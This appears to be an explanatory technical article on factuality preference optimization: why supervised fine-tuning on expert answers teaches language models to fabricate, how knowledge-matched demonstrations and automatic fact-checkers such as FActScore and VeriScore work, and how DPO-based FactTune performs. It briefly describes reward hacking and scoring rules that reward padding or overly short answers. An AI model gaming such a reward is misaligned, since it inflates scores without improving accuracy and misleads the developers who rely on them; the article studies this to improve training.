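# Factuality Preference Optimization as an Alternative to Knowledge-Matched Demonstrations

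## How expert demonstrations teach a model to fabricate, and two ways to respond

Factuality preference optimization is a method of training a language model to fabricate less, meaning to state fewer false claims as fact. Researchers usually call fabrication "hallucination". The developer samples several answers from the model for each question, scores them with an automatic fact-checker, and trains the model to favor the more accurate ones. One of several reasons models fabricate is that developers teach them to answer questions by having them copy answers from people or stronger models, and those answers can include facts the model hasn't learned. A competing method edits the answers before training so that they include only facts the model has already learned.

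### Pretraining, demonstrations and preferences

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and in doing so it picks up a great deal of factual knowledge, which is stored in its parameters. But the pretrained model makes an awkward assistant. In an essay on reinforcement learning for chatbots, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) points out that such a model may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are natural continuations.

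Developers usually deal with this through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect demonstrations, each pairing an instruction with an example answer from a person or a stronger model. They then continue the next-word training on these pairs until the model reproduces the answers word by word, hoping it will also handle instructions it has never seen.

Training on demonstrations is often followed by preference training, in which the developer supplies only the instruction and the model writes the answers. A person or a program judges which answer is better, and training makes that answer more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on a fixed collection of answer pairs, without a separate reward model. Online reinforcement learning scores new answers from the current model and immediately updates the model.

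An expert asked to write a demonstration biography of Maja Jager, a Danish archer born in 1991, would look her up and give her date of birth, discipline and results. A small model may have seen her name only a few times in pretraining, or never. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked for this biography from a 4-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on ordinary human-written demonstrations. The model described a Swedish singer, born in Stockholm in 1989, who won a television talent contest and represented Sweden at Eurovision. Their fact-checker marked 21 of the 22 claims false, yet the answer had everything a good biography should have, including album titles and charity work.

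### Why imitation teaches guessing

Suppose the expert's answer about Jager goes into the training data. If the model already associates her with archery, training strengthens the link between the request and that stored knowledge, as the developer wants. If it doesn't, Goldberg sees two possible results. The model may memorize this one answer, which does little harm or good. Or it may generalize, in which case it learns to answer a request for a biography with a specific birth date whether or not it has one stored.

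Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had made the argument in more abstract form. The expert acts on information that the imitator lacks. Write *x* for the expert's text and *h* for the missing information. The best the imitator can do is to match the overall distribution

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h).

Sampling from that distribution amounts to drawing a value of *h* from the model's prior and then writing *x* as though *h* were an observed fact. In the Jager case, the model in effect draws "Swedish singer" and fills in matching details with an expert's confidence. This would explain why the invented biography is so coherent. Gao's main worry was that nothing in the output marks where the guessing began.

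Training on a stronger model's answers carries the same risk. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to fabricate more often, because those answers draw on facts the small models lack. Goldberg adds that a model trained this way may also learn to decline questions that it could have answered but the stronger model could not.

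Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, turned the argument into a testable hypothesis. On training examples outside its knowledge, a model cannot easily learn the right answers, but it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. They use the term "blind guess" for the single distribution of answers that, regardless of the question, minimizes the loss over all unfamiliar training examples. They predict that the model will fall back on this guess whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

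Their tests used Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. In a multiple-choice task, they arranged the training data so that correct answers were split evenly between B and C for unfamiliar questions and evenly among A to D for familiar ones. As new questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved toward an even split between B and C. In a trivia task, they labeled the unfamiliar training examples "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. A control model was trained on just as many "I don't know" labels, assigned regardless of familiarity, and its use of the phrase did not vary with familiarity.

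They also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward of +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining (declining to answer) also scored −3, and abstained when it scored 0. A random guess among four options earns −1.75 on average, which is better than −3 and worse than 0. A model's behavior on unfamiliar questions therefore depends on what training rewards in those cases, and both remedies below rely on this.

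### What unknown facts do in question answering

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured the damage in a controlled experiment. To find out which facts Google's PaLM 2-S already knew, they asked the pretrained model short questions such as "Where is Paris located?", using ten prompts per question and collecting 17 answers per prompt. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct, and sorted known facts into three grades by how reliably the model produced them. They then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, with the share of unknown facts ranging from none to all.

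The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the point of best performance on a validation set, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had absorbed few of the unknown facts, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had absorbed everything, and accuracy on new questions fell in step with the unknown share. A linear fit over all the runs gave

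accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known share learned) − 8.3 × (unknown share learned),

in percentage points, with each share taken as a fraction of the whole training set. The fit explained 86% of the variance. Each unknown fact learned thus did about as much harm as each known fact did good.

In the most extreme case, a model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the early stopping point and 25.8% after full training. On questions whose answers the pretrained model had known most firmly, its score fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Training caused these errors about things the model had known, even though all the training answers were correct.

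Stopping early is therefore a partial defense, although Gekhman and colleagues warn that it may work less well on a mixture of tasks with different best stopping points. Relabeling the unknown half of a mixed training set as "I don't know" also helped. The model then answered between 56% and 59% of the questions, and its accuracy on those held at 61.8% through full training. Training only on the most firmly known facts gave lower accuracy at the early stopping point (40.5%) than training on facts the model recalled only some of the time (43.6%), which complicates any plan to match training data to knowledge.

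Accuracy also dropped on kinds of question that were absent from training, by up to 6 points, compared with up to 14 on the trained kinds. Gekhman and colleagues interpret the drop on untrained kinds as a sign that the model had picked up a habit of answering without grounds.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) dispute this reading in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, which shares an author with the earlier paper. They repeated the experiment on newer open models, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and found that the effect is not specific to PaLM 2. In a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on firmly known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then dropped by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Without unknown facts in the training data, accuracy held at about 96%.

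To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues trained models on invented places assigned to real countries and varied only the names. Training on a million places with plausible names such as "Bergadena" lowered the model's score on real places by 39 points. Training on a million places with random identifiers for names lowered it by 4 points at most. The model had no basis for the answers in either set, so if the drop came only from a habit of guessing, it should have been similar in both. The researchers conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts that have similar internal representations. A penalty that kept the model's outputs close to those of an earlier copy of itself reduced the drop from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts.

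The two explanations are compatible because they mostly concern different failures. Kaplan and colleagues measured facts that the model once had and could no longer produce. The biography of Jager concerns facts the model probably never had. Kang and colleagues' experiments are more direct evidence for that case, because changing the labels on unfamiliar examples changed the replies to unfamiliar questions.

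### What unknown facts do in ordinary instruction data

Short questions with one-word answers differ greatly from the material developers use to train assistants. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, had already found that models fabricated more in long answers after training on biographies written with the help of retrieved documents. Becker and colleagues then looked for unknown facts in real demonstrations, using 3,468 answers that volunteers wrote for the Open Assistant project.

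The researchers used a stronger model to break each answer into atomic claims, each a single piece of information that can be checked on its own. For every claim that required factual knowledge, the stronger model wrote five questions, and the pretrained model answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two questions got a confirming answer and at most two got a contradicting one. By this test, about a fifth of the factual claims in a respected human-written dataset were unknown to the models meant to imitate it (20.6% for Qwen3 4B and 19.3% for OLMo 3 7B, another open model).

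For the main experiment, the team built three training sets for Qwen3 4B from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The answers retained only known factual claims in one set, equal numbers of known and unknown claims in another, and only unknown claims in the third. The team then tested each trained model on 500 entities from WildHalu, a benchmark in which about half the entities have no Wikipedia page, and on biographies of 500 people who have one. Factual precision is the share of an answer's atomic claims that the evidence supports, excluding refusals.

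| Known share of factual claims in training | Test set | Factual precision | Supported claims | Refusals (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | WildHalu | 84.7% | 5,418 | 97 |
| 50% | WildHalu | 78.7% | 5,806 | 45 |
| 0% | WildHalu | 79.0% | 4,458 | 22 |
| 100% | Biographies | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | Biographies | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | Biographies | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

Training on known claims alone raised precision by 6 points on WildHalu and 12 on biographies, compared with the half-and-half mixture. Much of that gain came from refusals, as the model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies instead of 13. Supported claims fell by more than a third, but false claims fell faster. Estimating from the table, the biographies contained roughly 6,500 false claims with the mixture and 2,500 with known claims alone.

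The other striking result is that precision in the 50% and 0% settings differs by no more than half a point on both test sets. In Gekhman and colleagues' data, the harm grew steadily with the share of unknown material, whereas here a half share reduced precision about as much as a full one. The refusals in the training data may be part of the reason. They were mainly for prompts the model knew less about, so when the remaining answers contained only known claims, the contrast between refusals and answers indicated where the model's knowledge ended. When those answers also included unknown claims, the contrast was weaker, much as it was for Kang and colleagues' control model. Becker and colleagues did not test this explanation.

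The training answers also differed in length, averaging 16.5 claims at 100%, 13.8 at 50% and 12.6 at 0%, because unknown claims are scarcer. This probably accounts for some of the missing detail at 0%. The experiment also covers only one model and one dataset. But it does show the effect in the kind of long answers people actually ask for, which the earlier question-answering work could not.

### Two ways to respond

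One response is to change the demonstrations so that they stay within what the pretrained model knows. There are three main ways of producing such knowledge-matched demonstrations:

- **Regenerate.** Lin and colleagues' FLAME method replaces the human answer with one written by the pretrained model itself whenever an instruction calls for facts.
- **Filter.** A method by Wu and colleagues (2025) deletes the claims about which the model is most uncertain, judging by the probabilities it assigns to them.
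- **Rewrite.** In Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite, which had the highest precision of the methods they compared, a stronger model rewrites the expert's answer without the claims that the pretrained model cannot consistently recall.

Recall Rewrite can delete true claims. One Open Assistant answer included the correct claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen3 4B gave 27% every time, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, so Recall Rewrite removed the sentence.

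The other response leaves the demonstrations alone and corrects the model afterwards. The developer runs SFT on the expert answers as usual, then samples several answers from the fine-tuned model for each prompt and has a fact-checker score them. Two answers to the same prompt form a factuality preference pair, and the one with higher factual precision is preferred. DPO on many such pairs, or online reinforcement learning with the same score as a reward, shifts the model toward its more accurate answers. For a prompt about Jager, the model might produce one biography that lists many albums and another that gives little beyond her name. The second would score higher, so training would favor it.

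Goldberg argues for this route because nobody has to find out what the model knows. Made-up details are usually wrong, so over time inventing them scores worse than relying on stored knowledge. He adds that if the model never says "I don't know", there is no such answer to reward, so the developer may need to add some demonstrations of it first. The two responses can also be combined, as in FLAME, which uses both regenerated demonstrations and factuality preference pairs.

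Developers have good reasons to keep expert answers intact, because the answers teach a model how to organize an explanation, how much to include, and what a complete answer looks like, as well as facts. Lin and colleagues credit human-written answers with strong instruction-following, and FLAME keeps them for every prompt that does not call for facts. Editing can damage these qualities. Recall Rewrite turned 302 of 3,467 answers into refusals, 95 of them involving code. One refusal replaced the answer to a logic puzzle about pizza, even though the procedure had removed no claims from that answer. The damage is concentrated in these refusals, though, and the median surviving answer kept 97% of its length.

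Matching also has to be redone for every new pretrained model, because each model knows different things. For one model and 3,468 answers, Becker and colleagues paid about $44 to use the stronger model. At that rate, a million answers would cost nearly $13,000. A large laboratory can afford this, but they say that large training pipelines will need cheaper ways to probe knowledge. Correction afterwards also requires some repeated work, since preference pairs built from a model's own answers are specific to that model, but the expert demonstrations and the fact-checker can be reused.

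Correcting a model after it has learned from demonstrations requires a reliable score. Gao warned in 2021 that a reward encourages a model to be as confident as its knowledge warrants, but also invites reward hacking, in which the model raises the score without improving what the score should measure. Schulman thought long answers were particularly difficult because they tend to mix true and false statements. Judging one answer better than another does not show how much more accurate it is, or which of its sentences are wrong.

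## Scoring the factual accuracy of an answer automatically

Even a single sentence can mix true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people check biographies written by ChatGPT against Wikipedia. The average sentence contained 4.4 separate facts, and 40% of the sentences combined supported facts with unsupported ones. A single verdict on a whole answer, or even on a sentence, would lose most of this information, so automatic scorers work on atomic claims. They generally follow four steps:

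1. A language model splits the answer into atomic claims. "Maja Jager is a Danish archer born in 1991" becomes three claims, about her nationality, her sport and her year of birth.
2. A search tool looks up evidence for each claim.
3. A language model reads each claim beside its evidence and decides whether the evidence supports it.
4. A formula turns the verdicts into one number.

### What counts as a claim, and as evidence

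Min and colleagues' FActScore checks whether a chosen source, in this case Wikipedia, supports a claim, which is easier to settle than whether the claim is true. An answer's score is its factual precision, the share of its claims that the source supports, and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. The method assumes that support is not open to debate, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies meet these conditions fairly well, which is why the researchers chose them.

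Retrieval can bring automatic scores much closer to human ones. When ChatGPT judged claims without retrieved text, it estimated the factual precision of biographies by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, at 82%, while human checkers found 42.5%. When ChatGPT was given Wikipedia passages, its estimate fell to 47.6%.

FActScore works poorly on other kinds of answer, as Song, Kim and Iyyer explain in *VERISCORE* (2024). It splits each sentence into claims without using the surrounding context, so it produces claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game." A checker can verify that claim only if it is given the right person's article. FActScore also treats opinions, advice and figures of speech as claims to verify.

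SAFE, a scorer published by Jerry Wei and colleagues in 2024, uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It adds a step that rewrites each claim to name its subject, so that the claim can be searched for, and another that discards claims irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues tried this procedure on five texts. The relevance step removed 11% of 211 claims, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant. The extraction step also produced claims like "3.2 is a number", which raise the score without informing the reader.

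VeriScore, Song and colleagues' scorer, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state in enough detail to check. The extracting model receives each sentence with its neighbors and the original question, so it can replace pronouns with names as it extracts claims. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments.

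| Scorer | What counts as a claim | Evidence | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Every piece of information, sentence by sentence | Wikipedia | Precision |
| SAFE | Every piece of information, rewritten and filtered for relevance | Google Search | F1@K |
| VeriScore | Only events and states that a source could confirm | Up to ten Google results per claim | F1@K |

(F1@K, explained below, combines precision with the amount of detail.)

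An unsupported claim may still be true. Song and colleagues had annotators label 320 claims using the search results for each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and left 42% undecided. VeriScore counts both contradicted and undecided claims as "unsupported", so only about one in sixteen unsupported claims had evidence against it. The researchers then investigated 15 of the undecided claims by hand. They confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, and could not settle the other 13.

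Some of these claims are hard to look up. One answer included the claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation, but probably not that one strengthened the other. Claims like this are common in explanations but rare in biographies, so a scorer that works well on biographies may penalize a good explanation.

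### Scoring without outside evidence

Some topics have no good reference text to check an answer against. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) therefore tested a scorer that uses the model's own confidence instead of retrieved evidence. The scorer relies on the finding that the answers a language model gives most consistently also tend to be the most accurate.

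GPT-3.5 extracts the atomic claims from the answer and turns each one into a question. For example, the claim that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris becomes "Where was Yo-Yo Ma born?" The pretrained model then answers each question 20 times, and the scorer groups equivalent answers. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest group. If 17 of the 20 answers were "Paris", the claim would score 0.85. The score for the whole answer is the average of its claims' scores.

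An ambiguous question can make the model's confidence in a fact look too low. When asked "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", the model might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, even if it would consistently answer "cello" to "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"

This method cannot detect errors that the model makes consistently. Qwen3 4B gave 27% every time for dark matter's share of all matter, so it would receive a perfect score for that mistake. As Tian and colleagues describe the procedure, the scorer also never checks whether the largest group agrees with the original claim. A biography that placed Ma's birth in Lyon would still earn 0.85 if 17 of the 20 new answers were "Paris".

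Even so, the scores were useful for training. Tian and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on factuality preference pairs from each scorer, starting from a fine-tuned model whose biographies were 70% accurate. Accuracy rose to 85% with confidence scores and 90% with FActScore. On medical questions, it rose from 64% to 70% and 78%, respectively. They also used FActScore to measure these results, which may have favored the model trained on its scores. But the difference suggests that outside evidence is worth using when it is available.

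### How the formula changes the winner

Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer, *T* the total number of claims, and *K* a target number of supported claims. Then

precision P = S / T,

recall R = min(1, S / K),

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R),

with F1@K set to zero if no claim is supported. "Recall" is a loose term here, since nobody has counted all the true facts that an answer could have included. *K* serves as a stand-in for that number.

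Suppose that answer A makes 20 claims, 12 of them supported, and answer B makes 8 claims, 7 of them supported.

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | Precision | Recall (K = 20) | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 0.875 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

Answer B has higher precision, but answer A has a higher F1@20. If they formed a preference pair, the choice of formula would determine whether training pushed the model toward short, careful answers or long, less reliable ones.

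The formulas also differ in when they reward an extra claim. An extra claim raises expected precision only if its chance of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision, which is 60% for A and 87.5% for B. As long as *S* is below *K*, F1@K simplifies to 2S / (T + K). An extra claim then raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score, which is 30% for A and 25% for B. F1@K can therefore reward a model for adding claims that are probably unsupported. Precision can instead reward a model for leaving claims out; when Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) optimized for factual accuracy alone in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the model learned to write much shorter answers.

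The result also depends on *K*. With *K* at 10 instead of 20, B would win on F1@K as well, by 0.78 to 0.75. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared, which gave 11 for everyday chatbot conversations and 32 for a set of fact-seeking questions. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims instead. Either way, a model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) scored the same biographies from one model with values of *K* taken from different groups of models. F1@K was 0.44 with *K* at 5 and 0.33 with *K* at 29.

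A scoring method must also specify how to treat answers without checkable claims. FActScore leaves out refusals, while Amatya and colleagues gave zero precision to any answer without claims. One of their models had learned to reply in one or two words, and its precision on a set of general instructions was 10% under this rule but would have been 78% if they had left out the answers without claims.

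### How far the scores can be trusted

Min and colleagues measured their scorer's error by comparing the average score it gave a model with the average from human checkers. For each of the three models, at least one version of the scorer came within 2 points of the human average, but no version did so for all three. The average can be close even when many individual verdicts are wrong. ChatGPT judged individual claims better than the smaller Llama-based checker, but its averages were too high because it usually erred by accepting unsupported claims. The best Llama-based version made errors in both directions, which largely canceled out.

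Cancellation helps when ranking models over hundreds of answers, but much less with a preference pair, which depends on the scores of just two.

Amatya and colleagues audited the individual verdicts of VeriScore. Two of them independently labeled 300 claims from six models without seeing the automatic labels. They saw each claim in context with up to ten search results, and judged only whether that evidence supported it. Where the two agreed, they judged 97% of the claims that VeriScore had accepted to be supported, but also 35% of those it had rejected.

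If these rates held for answers A and B, about 14.4 of A's 20 claims and 7.1 of B's 8 would actually have support. A's precision would rise from 60% to 72%, and B's from 87.5% to 89%, so B's lead would shrink from 27.5 points to 17. Mistaken rejections lower the scores of long answers with many rejected claims the most, which further encourages short answers in training.

These figures need some caution. The annotators agreed on only 78% of the claims, and those were probably the easier ones. The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones, so it does not represent ordinary answers. The audit also tested only how well VeriScore classifies claims against the retrieved evidence, so rejecting a true claim would still count as correct if the search found nothing.

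The choice of evidence has a larger effect. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the same biography claims with the same verifying model, using the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search. The precision of an untrained Llama 3.1 8B fell from 35% to 14%, and the other models that wrote long answers also lost about 20 points. The article passages supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The models' ranking also changed. A developer who uses Wikipedia alone to build preference pairs may therefore train a model to leave out true facts that Wikipedia does not mention.

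When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Both annotators also judged that 24 of the 300 audited claims were not claims. In one biography of a singer, VeriScore had extracted bare song titles and marked them supported. In another, it separately counted two versions of "was a community leader" that differed only slightly in grammar. It also gives full credit to supported claims that are irrelevant to the question.

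A scorer can be inaccurate in these ways and still be useful for training a model to be more accurate. Tian and colleagues had people check the answers of Llama 1 7B before and after training on FActScore preferences. For biographies, human-rated accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, while FActScore rose from 67% to 92%. For medical answers, human-rated accuracy rose from 66% to 84%, while FActScore rose from 53% to 81%. FActScore overestimated accuracy on biographies and underestimated it on medical answers, and it overstated the medical gain by about 10 points.

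### What scoring costs

Human checking is too expensive for most training. Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography, and Tian and colleagues cite about nine minutes of a professional fact-checker's time for each. Automatic checking with the best closed models was not much cheaper in 2024. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 to score 400 answers, or about $2.60 each. They then trained smaller open models for the same work. On one GPU, these models took about four hours to extract the claims from 400 answers and about two hours to verify 10,000 claims.

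Scoring an answer is slow because it involves many small tasks. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) reported in *VeriFastScore* that, for an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, VeriScore makes 14 calls to the extracting model, 23 web searches and 23 calls to the verifying model, taking about 100 seconds in total. Tian and colleagues sampled nearly 3,000 biographies to build their training pairs. Scoring that many answers one after another would take more than 80 hours at 100 seconds each, and would cost about $7,700 at $2.60 each.

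Rajendhran and colleagues reduced the work by training Llama 3.1 8B to extract and verify all the claims in a single pass. Their model searches once per sentence instead of once per claim, which lowered search costs by 39%, and the whole process is 6.6 times faster. Its scores for individual answers had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's. The correlation rose to 0.94 when the researchers ranked 12 models by average score, so the method is safer for comparing models than for choosing between two answers. GPT-4o, a stronger model, reached a correlation of only 0.33 when it was simply given three examples and asked to do everything at once.

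Chen and colleagues kept VeriScore's separate steps but ran them in parallel on a pool of servers. This cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, fast enough to score new answers during training. Their method requires much more hardware because a 70-billion-parameter model does both the extraction and the verification.

### When the scorer has to rely on its own knowledge

An option that requires less fact-checking is to run the fact-checker on a limited number of answers and train a reward model to predict its results. The reward model can then score new answers without looking anything up. But it relies on what it learned in training, so it can be wrong about unfamiliar facts in the same way as the model it is supposed to correct.

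Kang and colleagues showed this with the same kind of experiment they had used for question answering. They trained reward models to give correct answers a score of 1 and incorrect answers a score of 0. Familiar training questions had equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. As new questions became less familiar, the reward model's scores moved toward 1 if all the unfamiliar training examples had been correct and toward 0 if they had all been incorrect, whether or not the new answers were right.

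Scores that are too high do more harm than scores that are too low. For long answers, Kang and colleagues again awarded 2 points for each true fact and subtracted 3 for each false one, so a model does better by leaving out a guess that is probably wrong. If the reward model scores a false guess as true, the model being trained gains 2 points and learns to guess more. A score that is too low only teaches it to omit something it could have said.

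They therefore proposed conservative reward models, which give low scores to unfamiliar claims. The method depends on where the training answers come from. In their experiments, a standard reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which contain many facts outside Llama 2 7B's knowledge. It learns that unfamiliar details often score high, much as a model trained on expert demonstrations learns to supply such details. The conservative version learned from answers by a model built on Llama 2 7B. When that model writes about something unfamiliar, it usually fabricates details, so FActScore gives the answer a low score and the reward model learns to score unfamiliar details low.

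Each reward model learned from 10,000 answers labeled by FActScore. Kang and colleagues then used it in online reinforcement learning, and measured the average share of true facts in the resulting answers:

| Training | Biographies | Book and film plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

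The conservative reward model led to far fewer false facts per answer than the other and about as many true ones, so the gain did not come from leaving out true facts. However, FActScore both labeled the training data and graded the results. The SFT demonstrations were also single sentences from Wikipedia, so the experiment provides little evidence about longer answers.

The conservative method also loses some of the convenience of correcting a model afterwards, because the reward model must share the knowledge of the model being trained. A developer who switches to a new pretrained model would probably need to collect new answers, label them and retrain the reward model.

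## Building preference pairs from the model's own answers

Preference training needs comparisons between answers, and a fact-checker gives only a score for each answer. FactTune, the method that Tian and colleagues built around FActScore and their confidence scorer, turns scores into comparisons in six steps:

1. Collect prompts, such as "Write me a paragraph biography of Mary Wollstonecraft." They need no demonstrations attached.
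2. Sample *n* answers to each prompt at temperature 1, so that the model picks each word with exactly the probability it assigns to it. A pretrained model also needs a few examples in the prompt, to show it what an answer looks like.
3. Score every answer.
4. Compare each answer with every other answer to the same prompt, and mark the higher-scoring one as preferred. Drop ties.
5. Run SFT on all the sampled answers, good and bad.
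6. Train the resulting model on the pairs with DPO.

With *n* answers there are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs per prompt, so ten answers give 45. The first version of the paper had 296 people in its training set, which allows at most 296 × 45 = 13,320 pairs. The published version had 288 people, which allows at most 12,960. For medical questions, Tian and colleagues sampled six answers to each of 900 questions, which allows at most 13,500 pairs.

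Pairing every biography with every other in its set of ten produces 13,320 comparisons from only 2,960 fact-checked biographies. But the comparisons overlap heavily. The best of the ten biographies wins all nine of its comparisons and the worst loses all nine, while the fifth-best wins five and loses four. Early in training, when every pair counts equally, the pushes on the middle answers mostly cancel out, so the model learns mainly from the highest- and lowest-ranked ones.

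### What the DPO loss does

DPO adjusts the model to lower this quantity:

L = −E [ log σ( β log( π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ) ) ]

- *x* is the prompt, *y₁* the preferred answer and *y₂* the rejected one.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole answer *y*. π_ref(y|x) is the probability under the reference model, the frozen copy from which training started.
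- The logarithm of their ratio is positive if training has made the answer more probable and negative if it has made it less probable.
- β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the reference model. A smaller β allows more drift.
- σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, the modeled chance that the preferred answer beats the rejected one.
- E is the average over all pairs.

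At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, the value Lin and colleagues used. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, the difference is 10, which β scales down to 1. Since σ(1) is 0.73, the loss falls to 0.31. The pair's influence on the model's updates is proportional to 1 − σ, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27, so pairs that the model still ranks badly now have more influence than this one.

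The formula comes from a standard goal in reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward *r* without straying far from the reference model:

maximize E [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

The ideal solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, a common model of paired comparisons, the chance that one answer beats another is σ of the difference between their rewards. The prompt term cancels out of that difference, leaving the expression inside the DPO loss. DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

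The formula has two drawbacks for improving factual accuracy. It uses only the order of the two answers, so a pair of biographies with 90% and 30% precision counts no more than a pair with 61% and 60%. It also depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so the loss can fall while both answers become less probable, as long as the rejected answer's log-probability falls further.

### What FactTune achieved

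The published version of the paper uses test sets of 125 people and 100 conditions, about twice as many as the first version. The accuracy percentages in the discussion of scorers above come from the first version. The table gives the average number of correct and incorrect claims per answer, as counted by FActScore. For the last column, the preference pairs came from the scorer that uses the model's own confidence.

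| Starting model (7 billion parameters) | Task | Before DPO | FActScore pairs | Confidence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 after SFT on sampled answers | Biographies | 13.5 / 6.5 | 19.3 / 2.8 | 11.7 / 3.5 |
| Llama 2 after SFT on sampled answers | Medical questions | 10.7 / 6.2 | 13.3 / 3.0 | 12.9 / 5.3 |
| Llama-2-Chat | Biographies | 21.4 / 6.3 | 20.0 / 4.4 | 19.1 / 5.0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | Medical questions | 9.6 / 6.7 | 11.9 / 6.2 | 12.6 / 7.2 |

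In the first two rows, training on FActScore pairs removed more than half of the incorrect claims and increased the number of correct ones, so the model was not just leaving things out. Two methods that intervene while the model is writing, without preference training, removed far fewer incorrect claims on the same biographies. The better of them left 5.6.

The writing became somewhat worse. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-4 which of two answers was more fluent, it chose the answer from the model trained on FActScore pairs over the SFT model's in 33% of 100 comparisons. The models trained on confidence scores won at least 75% of their comparisons. In the first version of the paper, Tian and colleagues describe biographies that give accurate facts out of chronological order.

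The first two rows also don't show whether DPO can undo a habit of guessing learned from answers that go beyond the model's knowledge, which is the question that matters most to a developer with expert demonstrations. The SFT stage used the sampled answers, so the starting model had never imitated an expert. Its 6.5 incorrect claims per biography reflect what a pretrained model makes up when asked for one, and the experiment shows that DPO can reduce that.

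Llama-2-Chat is closer to the developer's situation because Meta had already trained it to follow instructions, using demonstrations and human preferences, but its gains were much smaller. Incorrect claims fell by 30% in biographies and 7% in medical answers, while training on confidence pairs increased incorrect claims in medical answers. Previous training may have made the model harder to correct. The pairs may also have been a poor match for it, because Tian and colleagues say they sampled the answers from Llama 1 7B, an older model. The Llama 2 model in the first two rows had at least gone through SFT on those answers before DPO.

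### Why both answers should come from the model

A model that fabricates a lot will write poor preferred answers. One possible fix is to have something more reliable write them. Lin and colleagues tried this in a pilot study for FLAME, using Llama 2 7B to write ten biographies for each of 495 people, first from memory and then with ten retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt. They then trained models on different combinations of these texts and tested them on biographies of 183 other people.

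| Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct / incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, writing from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Untrained, writing with retrieved passages | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies written from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with passages | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, both answers from memory, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
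| DPO, preferred answer written with passages, rejected answer from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

The passages made the biographies 16 points more accurate, but SFT on these biographies produced a worse model than SFT on the model's own. Expert demonstrations have the same problem, and here Wikipedia takes the place of the expert. Training the model with DPO to prefer the retrieval-based biographies made the problem far worse, with 11 more false claims per answer than SFT on the same biographies and slightly fewer true ones.

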